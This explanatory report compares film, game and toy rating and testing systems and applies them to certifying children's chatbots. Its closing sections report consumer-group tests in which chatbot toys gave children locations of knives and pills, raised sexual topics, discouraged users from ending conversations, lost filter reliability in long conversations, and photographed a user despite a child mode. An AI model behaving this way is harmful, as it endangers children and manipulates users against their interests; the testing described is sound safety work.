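Other streaming services are now following Netflix. Amazon's Prime Video began rating its own British catalogue in July 2025, after a 12-month pilot. For the British launch of HBO Max in March 2026, the BBFC used an AI tool that flagged violence, nudity and strong language for its staff, who then decided each rating. The BBFC says they got through the whole catalogue in six months, and that the work would otherwise have taken about 1,570 working days of staff time. All of these methods depend on having finished titles that a person or program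 can check scene by scene.

### From content to features

For most of their history, rating bodies have judged what a film or game shows. Online games raised other concerns, about spending, contact with strangers and compulsive play, that reviewing a game's scenes would not reveal. The ESRB addressed these with notices called interactive elements, which do not change the age rating. It introduced them in 2011 with a scheme for mobile apps.

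Germany went further, and since 2023 its game rating body, the USK, has counted such features towards the age grade itself. About one in three of the affected games got a higher rating as a result, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026). In September 2024, Australia set a minimum rating of M (an advisory grade for mature audiences) for games with paid loot boxes, and R 18+ for games with simulated gambling.

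The number of R 18+ ratings from the IARC system rose from 1,944 in 2023–24 to 7,501 in 2024–25, and the new Australian rule is probably the main reason. Australian Classification's *Latest classification decisions* for July 2026 lists a game rated R 18+ for simulated gambling among several puzzle games rated G. Chat between players appears there as advice beside the age rating, much as it does in America.

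PEGI's criteria of June 2026 are the most detailed of the four. Each feature sets a minimum grade:

| Feature | Minimum PEGI grade |
|---|---|
| Rewards for coming back, such as daily quests | 7 |
| Offers limited by time or quantity | 12 |
| Loss of items or progress for staying away | 12 |
| Paid random items | 16 |
| Purchases tied to cryptocurrency or NFTs | 18 |
| Chat with no blocking or reporting | 18 |

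Suppose a farming game has no violence or bad language. Its daily quests alone would give it a rating of 7. A special offer with a countdown timer would raise the rating to 12, and a paid packet of mystery seeds would raise it to 16, because the game gets the highest minimum age set by any of its features. If the developer removed the packets, the rating would drop back to 12. In North America, the same game could keep an Everyone rating throughout, with notices about the purchases.

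These ratings are based more on judgement than on proof of harm. The academics PEGI consulted said there was no hard evidence that loot boxes harm children or lead them to gamble, but PEGI still chose a 16. It gave a 12 to games that punish players for staying away, on the grounds that younger children don't understand that kind of pressure. Both decisions seem reasonable as precautions, though parents may assume there is more research behind a 16 than there is.

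Rating games on features such as chat and spending can also push companies towards safer designs, at least in theory. PEGI expects to give very few 18 ratings for unprotected chat, because most companies already have basic safeguards. In Germany, a game can get a lower rating if spending is switched off until a parent turns it on. Publishers used this option for only one game in two years, according to Better Internet for Kids. They apparently valued the purchases more than the lower rating.

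### Hot Coffee

The ESRB's reliance on disclosure failed most famously with *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The game's makers had built an interactive sex scene, then blocked players from reaching it but left it in the code. The publisher did not tell the ESRB about the scene, and the raters gave the game a Mature rating. In mid-2005 a player released a modification, known as "Hot Coffee", that unlocked the scene.

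The ESRB investigated and changed the game's rating from Mature to Adults Only. This raised the recommended age only from 17 to 18, but most American shops stopped selling the game. To get the Mature rating back, the publisher had to stop selling the original version and produce one without the scene. The lost sales and returned copies were presumably a heavier punishment than any fine the ESRB could have imposed at the time.

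The publisher could argue that players had to alter the game to see the scene. The ESRB responded by widening its disclosure rules, and publishers must now report any relevant content in the finished disc's code, even if players can't reach it in normal play. The ESRB says it had been able to fine companies since 2000 and raised the maximum fine for failing to disclose content to $1 million in 2006. That year it also moved *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* from Teen to Mature, after a modification exposed nudity in the game's art files and the board found more violence than a Teen rating allowed.

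The ESRB relies on fines mainly for boxed games, because it can't easily change labels already on shelves. For downloaded games, it can correct the rating in the online store, which it considers an effective penalty in itself. PEGI has a complaints board and an enforcement committee, but it says its plans for stronger enforcement put sanctions last, after making the process more visible. Its main power over publishers is that they can't release a game on most consoles without a rating.

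### Updates and games made by players

A game's rating usually also covers its later expansions. If new content goes beyond the existing rating, the publisher must submit it to the ESRB, which may give the expansion a separate rating. Google says developers on Google Play must fill in the rating questionnaire again when an update would change any of their answers. In both cases the company decides whether a change needs reporting, although later checks may find changes it should have reported.

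In October 2026 PEGI also began to review existing games under its new criteria. It is concentrating on online games that companies keep updating, because relabelling an old football game achieves little when next year's version will soon replace it. Both new and old games with loot boxes will be rated 16. The criteria on pressure to keep playing are harder to apply to older games, because PEGI never recorded which of them use it.

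Games made by players are a much larger problem. PEGI counts several million of them on platforms such as Fortnite and Roblox, many made by amateurs. In Fortnite, the creator of each new "island" must complete the IARC questionnaire before submitting the island for moderation, according to Epic Games' *Creative Islands*. Roblox has agreed to adopt the same system. Rating each game separately makes more sense than giving the whole platform one rating, since a parent can allow a racing game and block a horror game. But many of the people answering the questions are amateurs, some of them probably children, and the threat of a large fine means little to them.

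### Which steps would work for a chatbot

The film board's method would soon fail for a chatbot. Raters can't read all of its replies, and because every copy must match the rated version, the certificate would become invalid whenever the maker changed a setting. Netflix's method has the same weakness because its tags describe existing scenes.

The ESRB's method is more promising, since the board designed it for products too large to view in full. A chatbot's maker could fill in a form about the product and submit the worst conversations from its own testing, as game publishers do with their most extreme scenes. The certifier would still need to run its own tests, because a maker that had done little testing would have few conversations to submit.

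Disclosure is harder for chatbots in one respect, because nobody writes their replies in advance. The game company could have reported the Hot Coffee scene because somebody had written it, but a chatbot's maker may not know that a certain line of questioning gets past the filters. A fair rule would cover what the maker does know, including its test results, the complaints it receives and the failures it finds after release. Fines for hiding these could work much as they do for games, although $1 million would hardly deter the largest AI companies.

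Google's rule on updates would be too weak for AI. It requires a developer to answer the questionnaire again only if the answers would change, but a new model can behave quite differently without changing any answers. A form about the app's features would probably have missed the protections that got worse with ChatGPT for Teens. A certifier would do better to list the changes that require new tests, such as a new model or new hidden instructions, than to let the maker decide.

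Grades for features would be the easiest part to copy. An examiner can check whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, sends messages urging a child to come back, or has a button for reporting a bad reply, without predicting what it will write. PEGI's rule on games that punish players for staying away could apply almost unchanged to a companion chatbot that takes away a child's progress in the "relationship" after a few days of silence. But a chatbot could have every recommended safeguard and still give a 10-year-old dangerous advice about dieting, so grading its features could not replace testing its replies.

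## How accurate and consistent the ratings are

A rating can be accurate in several senses. The label may match what is in the product, two raters may give the same grade, the grade may mean the same today as it did twenty years ago, or it may predict which products harm children of a given age. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. If all the raters follow the same poor rule, for example, they will agree with each other and still mislead parents. Researchers have mostly compared labels with content, because anyone with a console and enough time can do it. They have done the least work on whether ratings predict harm, which is presumably what parents care about most.

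### Playing the games and checking the box

Between 2001 and 2006, Kimberly Thompson and Kevin Haninger of Harvard's School of Public Health, with colleagues, played samples of American console games and compared what they saw with the ESRB's content descriptors. This comparison tests whether the descriptors match the content, but not whether the age ratings are right.

Thompson and Haninger (2001), in *Violence in E-rated video games*, played 55 games rated E (for everyone) and found intentional violence in 35 of them, where it took up 31% of playing time on average. Of the 32 games with no violence descriptor, 14 contained violence. The researchers did not pick the games at random, so this last share may not hold for all 672 E-rated games then available. The ESRB's president, Arthur Pober, disputed their definition of violence, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). The E rating allowed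 "minimal violence", but the researchers objected that many games contained a great deal of violence.

The study of games rated T, for teenagers, was stronger, because the researchers drew a random sample from all 396 titles released by April 2001. Haninger and Thompson (2004), in *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, played 81 games for at least an hour each. In 39 of them (48%), they saw content that could have earned a descriptor but had none. The labels were very good on violence and poor on almost everything else:

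| Content | Games where researchers saw it | Games where they saw it and the box listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 79 | 77 |
| Blood | 34 | 22 |
| Sexual themes | 22 | 16 |
| Profanity | 22 | 14 |
| Alcohol, tobacco or drugs | 12 | 1 |

The last study covered games rated M, for ages 17 and up. The researchers sampled a quarter of the 147 M-rated games for the consoles of the time and found content not noted on the box in 81% of the sample, according to the Harvard Gazette (2006).

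The ESRB (2006) replied the same day. It pointed out that, by the study's own count, 97% of the games containing violence had a descriptor for it. It also said that descriptors were meant to explain why a game got its rating, not to list everything in it. An M rating already warns of intense violence, blood, sexual content or strong language, so the ESRB thought listing every fleeting instance would only clutter the box.

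This is a good defence of the M-rated labels, since a parent who buys an M-rated game for a 10-year-old has been warned. It is less convincing for an E-rated game with violence and no descriptor, because an E rating implies that parents needn't worry. The researchers' broad definitions probably inflated their counts. But they must also have missed some content, because an hour is a small part of a game that takes 50 hours to finish. In seven of the T-rated games, they never saw content listed on the box, most likely because it came later.

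### Whether raters agree

The best figures on agreement between raters come from Kijkwijzer, the Dutch system in which companies' own coders rate films and programmes by questionnaire. NICAM, the industry body that runs it, trains the coders and checks samples of their work.

In 2005 NICAM sent every coder a disc with three clips of 10 to 15 minutes each. On one clip, 97% of the coders reached the rating that NICAM considered correct, but on the other two only 68% and 69% did, according to *Metatoezicht NICAM* (2006), a letter from the Dutch media regulator (Commissariaat voor de Media). NICAM blamed the use of clips, because the questionnaire asks whether something happens "often", which is hard to judge from an extract. In its spot checks of real ratings that year, NICAM found that 93% of cinema films and 83% of television programmes were rated correctly.

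The figures for 2018 were similar, at 93% for cinema and 86% for television, according to the Dutch government. The figure for video on demand rose from 67% in 2015 to 89% in 2018. In an official evaluation, *Evaluatie NICAM*, Mulder, van Mil and colleagues (2020) judged the ratings reliable, although they noted that the regulator had seen accuracy slipping for cinema and television. Coders who do badly in the yearly test have to retake it. The average rating cost NICAM only €91 in 2018, down from €139 in 2015, because the number of ratings had grown by half while total costs had barely changed.

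However, "correct" here means the rating that NICAM itself would have given. Spot checks can show that coders apply the questionnaire properly, but not that the questionnaire gives sensible ages. *Evaluation of Classification System* (Steenmeijer, 2004) reported that a Dutch parents' association complained in 2004 that ten films were rated too low. The association could have been right even if the coders had answered every question correctly.

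One way to check ratings is to compare them across countries. The Commissariaat voor de Media reports that, for 36 films, 90% of the foreign ratings matched the Dutch ones. That comparison left out France, which tends to give films lower ages than its neighbours, so the true level of agreement across Europe is lower.

Another way to check a rating is to ask parents to rate the same product without relying on the official grade. Walsh and Gentile (2001), in *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings*, trained 55 adults, nearly all parents or grandparents, to do this for 276 films, 253 television programmes and 166 games from the late 1990s. At least five people judged each product separately. The researchers averaged their scores and used them to class each product as "suitable", "use caution" or "not recommended" for each of three age groups.

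| Official grade | Age group | Suitable | Use caution | Not recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G film | 3–7 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| PG film | 8–12 | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| PG-13 film | 13–17 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| TV-14 programme | 13–17 | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| E game | 3–7 | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| E game | 8–12 | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| T game | 13–17 | 43% | 39% | 18% |

Walsh and Gentile concluded that the industry ratings were too lenient, especially for teenagers. They agreed with the industry about nearly everything it had marked as unsuitable for children.

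The test was rather strict, because it counted a rating as valid only if the panel called the product suitable. PG and PG-13 are warnings to parents, so a panel that said "use caution" was close to agreeing with the official rating. If "use caution" counts as agreement, the panels rejected only 8% of PG-13 films for teenagers. They still rejected half of the programmes rated TV-14, which is hard to attribute to the strict test. Ratings with similar names also reflected different standards. For children aged 8 to 12, the panels rejected 8% of PG films but 38% of programmes rated TV-PG.

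Parents' general approval is weaker evidence than these comparisons, because parents apparently approve of two rating systems even where they disagree. The ESRB cited research in which parents agreed with its ratings 82% of the time. In a random survey, 87% of parents agreed with the verdicts of Walsh and Gentile's panels, but those panels had found fewer than half of T-rated games clearly suitable for teenagers.

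In a later national survey led by Gentile, only 5 to 6% of parents said that film, television or game ratings were always accurate, according to Iowa State University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study*. Most parents may still find most ratings acceptable, since a few inaccurate ratings are enough to rule out "always". Gentile concluded that age ratings must be invalid if parents disagree about which content suits which age, which seems too strong. Disagreement limits how well a single age can serve all parents, but a rough age is still useful, particularly alongside a description of the content that lets each family apply its own standard.

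### Ratings creep

Studies of American films suggest that films with a given rating have come to contain stronger content over time, a drift called ratings creep. A parent who remembers the PG-13 films of the 1980s may therefore expect today's to be milder than they are.

Thompson and Yokota, in *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* (2004), tested whether film ratings had become more lenient. They compared the official ratings with scores for violence, sex and profanity from independent review services for parents, and concluded that films released in 2003 contained more of all three, on average, than films with the same rating a decade earlier. This method assumes that the reviewers' own standards stayed the same. If the reviewers had also become more tolerant, the ratings would have loosened more than the study found.

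For *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (2013), Brad Bushman and colleagues had coders watch a sample of the top-grossing films since 1950 and record violence and gun use. Gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, the first full year of the rating. By the end of the period, PG-13 films had at least as much gun violence as R films.

The raters could have allowed more gunfire in PG-13 films without breaking their own rules, because their limit applies to realistic violence, and a superhero film can have a lot of gunfire with little blood or pain. Studios also have a strong financial reason to make such films. A count of gun scenes therefore overstates how far the raters' standards have moved, but it does show that parents can now learn less from a PG-13 rating about how much shooting to expect.

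Rating boards can also reply that their standards are meant to change. The American board tries to give each film the rating that most parents would choose, and the BBFC consults the public every few years and revises its guidelines in response. On this view, a board that still applied the standards of 1985 would be inaccurate. The argument is reasonable for swearing, where the main question is what offends people, but weaker for anything that might injure a child, because something does not become safer when parents get used to it. The argument is also somewhat circular, since what parents tolerate depends partly on what they and their children have already watched under the existing ratings.

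### Loot boxes as a test of accuracy

Loot boxes are a good test of whether rating bodies get simple facts right, because whether a game sells random items for money is much closer to a yes-or-no question than whether its violence is "minimal". In April 2020 the ESRB and PEGI both announced a label for loot boxes, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)".

Xiao (2023), in *Beneath the label*, checked whether PEGI and the ESRB had put their loot box labels on the same games. Of the 66 games that both had rated and at least one had labelled, they disagreed on 40 (61%). The ESRB's label was missing in 35 of those cases. Most of the disagreements arose because PEGI had invited publishers to add the label to older games, while the ESRB applied it only to new submissions. The ESRB therefore labelled *FIFA 21* but not *FIFA 20*. Among the 31 games that both bodies had had a fair chance to label,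 Xiao found five (16%) in which one body had missed the loot boxes.

One of the five was *Genshin Impact*, among the highest-earning games in the world, which is built around paying for a random chance to get new characters. It went without the ESRB's label for more than two years. The publisher had not disclosed the feature, the raters did not notice it, and the ESRB's testers missed it after release because they concentrated on content that could change the age rating. The ESRB told Xiao that nobody had ever complained to it about an inaccurate label. PEGI's staff can miss loot boxes for a different reason. They play games before release, when the servers are often not yet connected and the in-game shop may be empty.

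Xiao's second test covered 100 popular games on Google Play, where ratings come from the IARC questionnaire. Earlier research had found loot boxes in all 100, but 71 had no label. He played those 71 again and found loot boxes in every one.

IARC replied that the label had reached Google Play only in February 2022 and that games rated earlier did not need it. Xiao was unconvinced because every game in his sample had received an update after that date, and he quickly found 11 more recent releases without the label. IARC later labelled most of the games he reported, but it handled them case by case. *Castle Clash* had 15 entries in the store, and IARC labelled only the one he had named.

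Human reviewers don't deserve credit for the whole difference between their 16% and the questionnaire's 71%, because the 16% leaves out most older games and the 71% includes them. With older games counted, the ESRB had no loot box label on 35 of 66 games (53%), even though its raters review material for every game. PEGI, which had gone back to its older games, lacked the label on only five. Rechecking old products when the rules change seems to matter about as much as having a person review new ones. The 16% is also probably too low, because it cannot include any game whose loot boxes both bodies missed.

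### Later studies of the app stores

Apple's store does not use IARC, and its record on loot boxes is no better. In 2023 the British games industry promised to disclose loot boxes before purchase by July 2024. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) examined the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Britain before and after that deadline. About four in five contained loot boxes, and only 23.5% of those disclosed them, always somewhere hard to find. Xiao and Lund sent Apple and the industry's trade body a list of the games that were breaking the rules before the deadline, and months later all of those games were still breaking them.

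In July 2024, 22 of the 34 games that Apple rated 4+, its lowest age rating, sold loot boxes. One game with that rating, *Toy Blast*, blocked anyone who said they were under 18.

Australian law now requires a rating of at least M for games that sell loot boxes, so missing a loot box makes the age rating itself wrong. A year after the rule took effect, 20% of the top 100 games on Apple's store and 48% of those on Google Play had a lower rating than the law required, according to the University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025). The maximum fine is about A$6,000, and some of these games earn millions of dollars a day. The researchers counted only games updated since the rule began, so companies could not argue that their games were too old for it to apply, according to the same team's article in Pearls and Irritations, *Loot boxes are still rife in kids' mobile games*.

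The team also compared every age each company gave for its game, in the stores and in its legal documents. Of 31 top-earning games, 30 had conflicting ages. *Gardenscapes* was rated G on Google Play and 4+ by Apple, but its privacy policy listed 16+. Some of these conflicts are innocent, because a privacy policy sets an age for handling personal data and a store rating sets one for content, but a parent could hardly be expected to know that.

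Errors of this kind now matter more in Europe too. When Xiao did his study, a missing label meant that parents weren't told a game had loot boxes. Loot boxes now raise a new game's PEGI rating to at least 16, so if a developer fails to mention them, the game could be rated as low as 3.

### Human examiners and makers' forms

The error rates do not sort neatly into low ones for human examiners and high ones for forms.

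| Ratings checked | Who supplied the answers | Who checked them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB and PEGI loot-box labels | Publisher | Staff, before release | 84% consistent |
| Dutch cinema films, 2018 | Company's trained coder | NICAM, by sample | 93% correct |
| Dutch television, 2018 | Company's trained coder | NICAM, by sample | 86% correct |
| Netflix's Australian tool, 2018 | Netflix | National board, by sample | 74% matched the board |
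| Google Play loot-box labels, 2023 | Developer | Rating bodies, rarely | 29% labelled |
| Google Play ratings in Australia, 2025 | Developer | Officials, about 1% of all IARC ratings | 52% complied |

These percentages measure different things, so small gaps between them mean little. Both Google Play studies covered only popular games, and one covered only games already known to have loot boxes, so their results may not hold for all apps. But the gap between the Dutch and Google Play figures is very large, and both systems rely on companies filling in a form about their own products.

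The Dutch coders have been trained, take a test every year and know that NICAM may check their work. A game developer has usually had no training and is unlikely to be checked. So the form itself is probably not the main problem. The Dutch system also covers far fewer products, and it is not obvious that anyone could train and test the developers of millions of apps.

### Whether a grade predicts harm

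None of these studies followed children to find out whether products with higher ratings did them more harm. Kijkwijzer would be the natural system to study, because its age ratings are meant to show when a programme might harm a child. Mulder and colleagues called the system valid because NICAM's own scientific committee had judged the questionnaire sound. In 2006 the Commissariaat voor de Media had relied on the number of complaints, foreign ratings and opinion surveys. Like the committee's judgement, these are reasonable things to consider, but they don't measure harm.

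Researchers who study harm sometimes use the ratings without testing them. The 2023 study *Is playing violent video games a risk factor for aggressive behaviour?* counted a game as violent if PEGI had rated it 16 or 18. It did not use PEGI's "Violence" descriptor because only 36.5% of the games with that descriptor were rated 16 or higher. Sorting games by age rating is sensible, but it assumes that the rating measures violence properly. To show that 16 is the right age, a study would also need to find that the same games harm 13-year-olds more than 17-year-olds.

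Testing whether age ratings protect children would be difficult. Children whose parents ignore ratings differ from other children in many ways, and few parents would let a researcher randomly assign their 10-year-old to play a horror game. So there is little evidence linking any particular age rating to measured harm, and no rating system appears to have been validated against what happens to children. The age limits may still be about right. They rest on the judgement of parents, raters and advisers, which is often the best evidence available.

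### What an AI grade could claim

An age certificate for a chatbot would be in the same position at first. The maker of Acorn, the imaginary chatbot for ages 9 to 12, could truthfully claim that it had passed stated tests with a stated error rate, but not that anyone had shown it to be safe for 9-year-olds. The label should avoid suggesting that anyone had, though parents would probably assume so anyway.

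A certifier could measure other kinds of accuracy from the start. Two laboratories could test the same version of Acorn separately and publish how often they agreed. To detect ratings creep, the certifier could keep a fixed set of old conversations and have its raters grade them again each year, mixed in with new ones so that the raters didn't know which were old. Film boards could have done this decades ago with old films. Regrading would also distinguish deliberate changes in standards, which the certifier could announce, from changes that nobody had noticed.

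The loot-box studies suggest that certifiers shouldn't rely on the maker's form even for simple facts, such as whether Acorn remembers past conversations or messages children to bring them back. PEGI's trouble with empty shops suggests that certifiers should test the live product through an ordinary child's account, because a version prepared for the examiner may lack the features that matter. When the criteria change, every certified chatbot should have to meet the new ones by a fixed date. A chatbot's maker would find it harder than a game publisher to object that its product is too old to comply, since it can update every copy at once.

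Evidence about harm would take longer to collect, but it might be easier to collect for chatbots than for films. A film studio doesn't know which children saw its film or how they were doing a month later. An AI company has records of what its chatbot wrote to each account. With the consent of parents and children, independent researchers could compare those records with later measures of sleep, mood or friendships. A certifier could make access for such research a condition of the certificate.

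## Testing toys before sale and recalling them afterwards

Toy tests, unlike film and game ratings, are directly linked to a known injury. Children under three put things in their mouths and sometimes choke on them, so American laboratories check whether any piece of a toy for that age is small enough to block a young child's throat. A toy that fails cannot legally be sold, whereas American film and game raters have no legal power to stop a sale.

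### Which age a toy is for

A toy maker can't avoid the rules for under-threes by printing "3+" on the box. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accepts the maker's stated age only if it is reasonable. It also considers how the toy is advertised and what age of child people commonly think it is for. In doubtful cases, its staff use guidelines, based on research into play, on what children of each age can do and what attracts them. The number of pieces, the strength needed to work the toy and its colours can all be evidence of the age it suits.

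A toy's age grade depends on which children would normally play with it. Federal rules list stuffed animals among the products that may be meant for children under three, and toddlers like to cuddle teddy bears, so a soft bear will usually have to meet the toddler rules whatever its label says. A model aircraft with 200 pieces will not have to, even though a toddler might get hold of one. Grading toys this way is more demanding than the app stores' questionnaires.

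### A bear in the laboratory

Suppose a company makes a talking teddy bear with plastic eyes 20 mm across and labels it 3+. The laboratory ignores the label and tests the bear as a toy for two-year-olds.

The main instrument is the small-parts cylinder, a metal tube 31.7 mm wide with a sloping floor, about 25 mm deep at one side and 57 mm at the other. It roughly matches the throat of a child under three. A toy fails if a loose part fits entirely inside the cylinder, in any position, without being squeezed. The bear has no loose parts, so it passes at first.

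The laboratory then treats the bear as a child might. These use-and-abuse tests differ by age:

| Test | Up to 18 months | 18 months to 3 years | 3 to 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops onto a hard floor | 10 from 4.5 feet | 4 from 3 feet | 4 from 3 feet |
| Twisting a part | 2 inch-pounds | 3 inch-pounds | 4 inch-pounds |
| Pulling a part | 10 pounds | 15 pounds | 15 pounds |
| Squeezing | 20 pounds | 25 pounds | 30 pounds |

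The forces used in toy tests mostly rise with the child's age, because older children are stronger. Drop tests are harsher for babies' toys, presumably because babies throw things out of cots and high chairs.

The bear survives its four drops, but an eye comes off when a technician pulls on it with 15 pounds of force. The eye fits in the small-parts cylinder, so the bear fails. The company can replace the plastic eyes with embroidered ones and submit new samples. If the toy had really been for four-year-olds, the company could have kept the small parts and printed a choking warning on the box.

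The laboratory also tests for lead and other harmful chemicals, checks that the battery compartment opens only with a tool, and measures how loud the bear's voice is. No required test covers what the bear says. That did not matter much when a talking toy had a dozen recorded phrases that anyone could check in a minute.

### The lead-paint recalls

Decades before 2007, the United States had banned small parts in toys for children under three and paint with more than traces of lead. But toy makers could sell a toy without first proving that it met these rules.

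In June 2007 the company RC2 recalled about 1.5 million wooden Thomas & Friends trains and accessories because the paint contained lead. In August Mattel, the largest American toy maker, recalled nearly a million Fisher-Price toys in the United States for the same reason. Both companies made the toys in China, where suppliers had used paint that exceeded the lead limit in force since 1978. A stricter limit alone would not have prevented this, because checks had failed to catch paint that broke the existing one.

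The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 lowered the limit on lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90. Its larger change was to require proof of compliance through outside tests and certificates, which American toys still need. The Act also raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations from about $1.8 million to $15 million.

The maker must test a certified toy again after a material change, meaning a change in design, manufacturing process or source of parts that could affect whether the toy meets the rules. If the bear's maker changes only the paint on its nose, it can test the new paint and keep the other results. Even without a change, a maker that keeps producing the toy must normally retest it at least once a year, or less often if it runs its own testing programme of an approved kind. The yearly test is useful because a supplier may switch materials without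 telling the maker, as happened in 2007.

### Fewer recalls, and costs for small makers

After the law, the CPSC's count of toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 31 in 2013. None of the 2013 recalls was for lead. Over roughly the same period, the CPSC and the customs service stopped nearly 10 million units of about 3,000 different toys that broke the rules.

The law probably caused much of the fall in recalls, particularly for lead, but measuring the fall from 172 exaggerates its effect. Regulators and companies were looking for unsafe toys much harder than usual after the 2007 scandal. Recalls also count only the problems that someone finds, so a regulator that made little effort to look would have few of them too.

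The cost of testing falls most heavily on small makers. Suppose the tests for a wooden train cost $1,000. That adds a cent to each train if a company sells 100,000 of them, and $10 if a carpenter sells 100. Makers of handmade toys protested, and at least one German firm, Selecta, stopped selling in the United States. The law allows in-house testing if the laboratory is protected from pressure by management, and Mattel got permission to use several of its own laboratories. Mattel was behind some of the largest recalls, so this must have angered small firms that had no history of lead paint but had to pay for outside tests.

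Congress eased the testing requirements for small companies in 2011. A company with total sales of about $1 million or less can now skip some of the outside tests for a product if it makes no more than 7,500 units a year. It must still use an outside laboratory to test for the most serious hazards, including lead paint and small parts, and its toys must meet every safety rule. This seems a sensible compromise for toys, but it would work badly for AI because a two-person company can release a chatbot that a million children use. The number of users would be a better criterion than the size of the company.

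### Getting a toy back

When a maker learns that a toy may be dangerous, it must tell the CPSC within 24 hours. The two usually agree on a recall, in which the company stops sales and offers a refund, repair or replacement. Shops can clear their shelves quickly, but families are much harder to reach because few of them register a toy and many never hear about the recall. According to CPSC figures from 2017, owners had returned about 6% of recalled consumer products or had them repaired. Owners must have already thrown away some of the rest, but the figure is low enough to make testing before sale much more valuable than fixing products afterwards.

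### Europe and the maker's own word

A European maker can often vouch for its own toy in a written declaration, without sending it to an outside laboratory. This is cheaper, but it means nobody independent has to check the toy before a child gets it. Many large makers use outside laboratories anyway because shops insist on it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) will replace the current rules from August 2030. It keeps self-declaration for most toys but requires the maker to assess a toy's hazards before sale. For digitally connected toys, the assessment should include risks to mental health where appropriate. A digital product passport will replace each toy's paper declaration. Shoppers, inspectors and customs officers will be able to scan a code to open this online record of the toy's compliance. The passport should make missing documents easier to spot at the border,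 but the maker still supplies the information, so it could still be false.

The regulation mentions mental health but sets no specific requirements for a toy's AI, which it leaves to the EU's general AI law, the AI Act. That law classes a toy as high-risk if its AI is a safety component and the toy needs an outside assessment. A chatbot that talks to a child for fun may not be a safety component. Connected toys that speak or film must also meet cybersecurity rules, in some cases with an outside check, but a toy that is secure against hacking could still give a four-year-old terrible advice. A European maker will therefore have to consider how its toy's conversation affects children, but may not have to have anyone outside the company assess it.

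### Sellers who skip the test

Neither outside testing nor self-declaration does much to stop sellers who ignore the rules. In 2024 the trade association Toy Industries of Europe reported that about 80% of the toys it had bought from third-party sellers on online marketplaces failed EU safety requirements. Of 19 toys from Temu, 18 posed a real safety risk. The association represents established toymakers that compete with these sellers, and it did not choose the toys at random, but an 80% failure rate is hard to explain by selection alone.

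Official figures also suggest a large problem. European authorities issued more than 4,100 alerts about dangerous products through the EU's Safety Gate system in 2024, and 15% concerned toys. When the EU reviewed its old toy rules, it concluded that they were generally effective but that many unsafe toys remained on the market.

America's compulsory laboratory tests have not kept all unsafe toys off the market either. The 40th edition of *Trouble in Toyland*, a yearly report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, warned about untested counterfeit toys, recalled toys, and toys with button batteries or powerful magnets, according to The Daily Signal's *‘Trouble in Toyland’ Sounds Alarm on AI Toys* (2025). If an overseas seller doesn't answer the CPSC's letters, the agency can often only publish a warning.

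Regulators can find an online marketplace more easily than the individual sellers who use it. In 2024 the CPSC ruled that Amazon was legally a distributor of the goods it stores and ships for other sellers, and so had to help recall them. The goods in the case included children's sleepwear that failed fire-safety rules. Amazon challenged the ruling in court the following year. Whatever the outcome, making marketplaces responsible looks more promising than adding tests, since the worst sellers already skip existing tests.

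### When the bear can talk about anything

A teddy bear with a chatbot inside can pass every physical test without anyone testing its conversation. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbot toys: the Kumma teddy bear, a stuffed rocket called Grok, and two robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the makers marketed them for children aged 3 to 12.

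Kumma did worst of the four toys tested. It told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and it discussed sexual topics in detail, according to *SB 867* (2026), an analysis for state legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also brought up sexual ideas that the testers had not mentioned. Two of the toys at times discouraged testers from ending the conversation, according to an extract published by FlowingData (2025).

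Kumma ran on GPT-4o from OpenAI, whose terms bar children under 13. OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker, FoloToy, a day after the report came out, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling its toys while it carried out a safety audit. Kumma was back on sale within weeks, and PIRG found that it no longer gave the problematic answers.

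The repair could in principle reach bears that children already had, but no outside laboratory had to approve it. A toy needs a new test only after a "material" change, meaning one that could affect its compliance with an existing rule, such as new paint on Kumma's nose. No toy safety rule covers conversation, so FoloToy could change the model that generates Kumma's replies without a new test.

OpenAI's suspension shows that a model supplier can act as a kind of regulator, with more immediate power over a toy company than the CPSC has. But suppliers seem careless about which developers they give access to. PIRG reported in March 2026 that more than 20 children's toys ran on ChatGPT technology. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG's researchers also built teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes, and the AI companies asked most would-be developers for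 little more than an email address and a credit card.

### The second round of tests

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and explained where to find dangerous household items, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. A tester who restarted the conversation after each question could have passed both toys, just as a technician who doesn't pull on a teddy bear's eyes could miss a loose one.

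Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, but Alilo's bunny, which is marketed for children as young as 3, gave explicit answers for the second year running. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the 2025 tests. Bad publicity can be enough to make a company fix its toy, but parents can't know in advance which companies will respond.

Miko 3 improved too, and was less likely than before to protest when a tester ended the conversation. Its maker told Newsweek that Miko beats leading general-purpose models in the company's own child-safety tests, that PIRG had found its safeguards the most consistent, and that it is "kidSAFE+ COPPA certified" (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). The certificate is real, but COPPA is the American law on children's online privacy. A company can handle a child's data properly and still sell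 a toy that gives bad answers, so parents could easily think the seal covers more than it does.

Some failures had nothing to do with what the model said. The Ropet robotic pet unexpectedly photographed a researcher even with its "Minor Mode" on, which was supposed to prevent this. An ordinary product tester could have found the fault in an afternoon.

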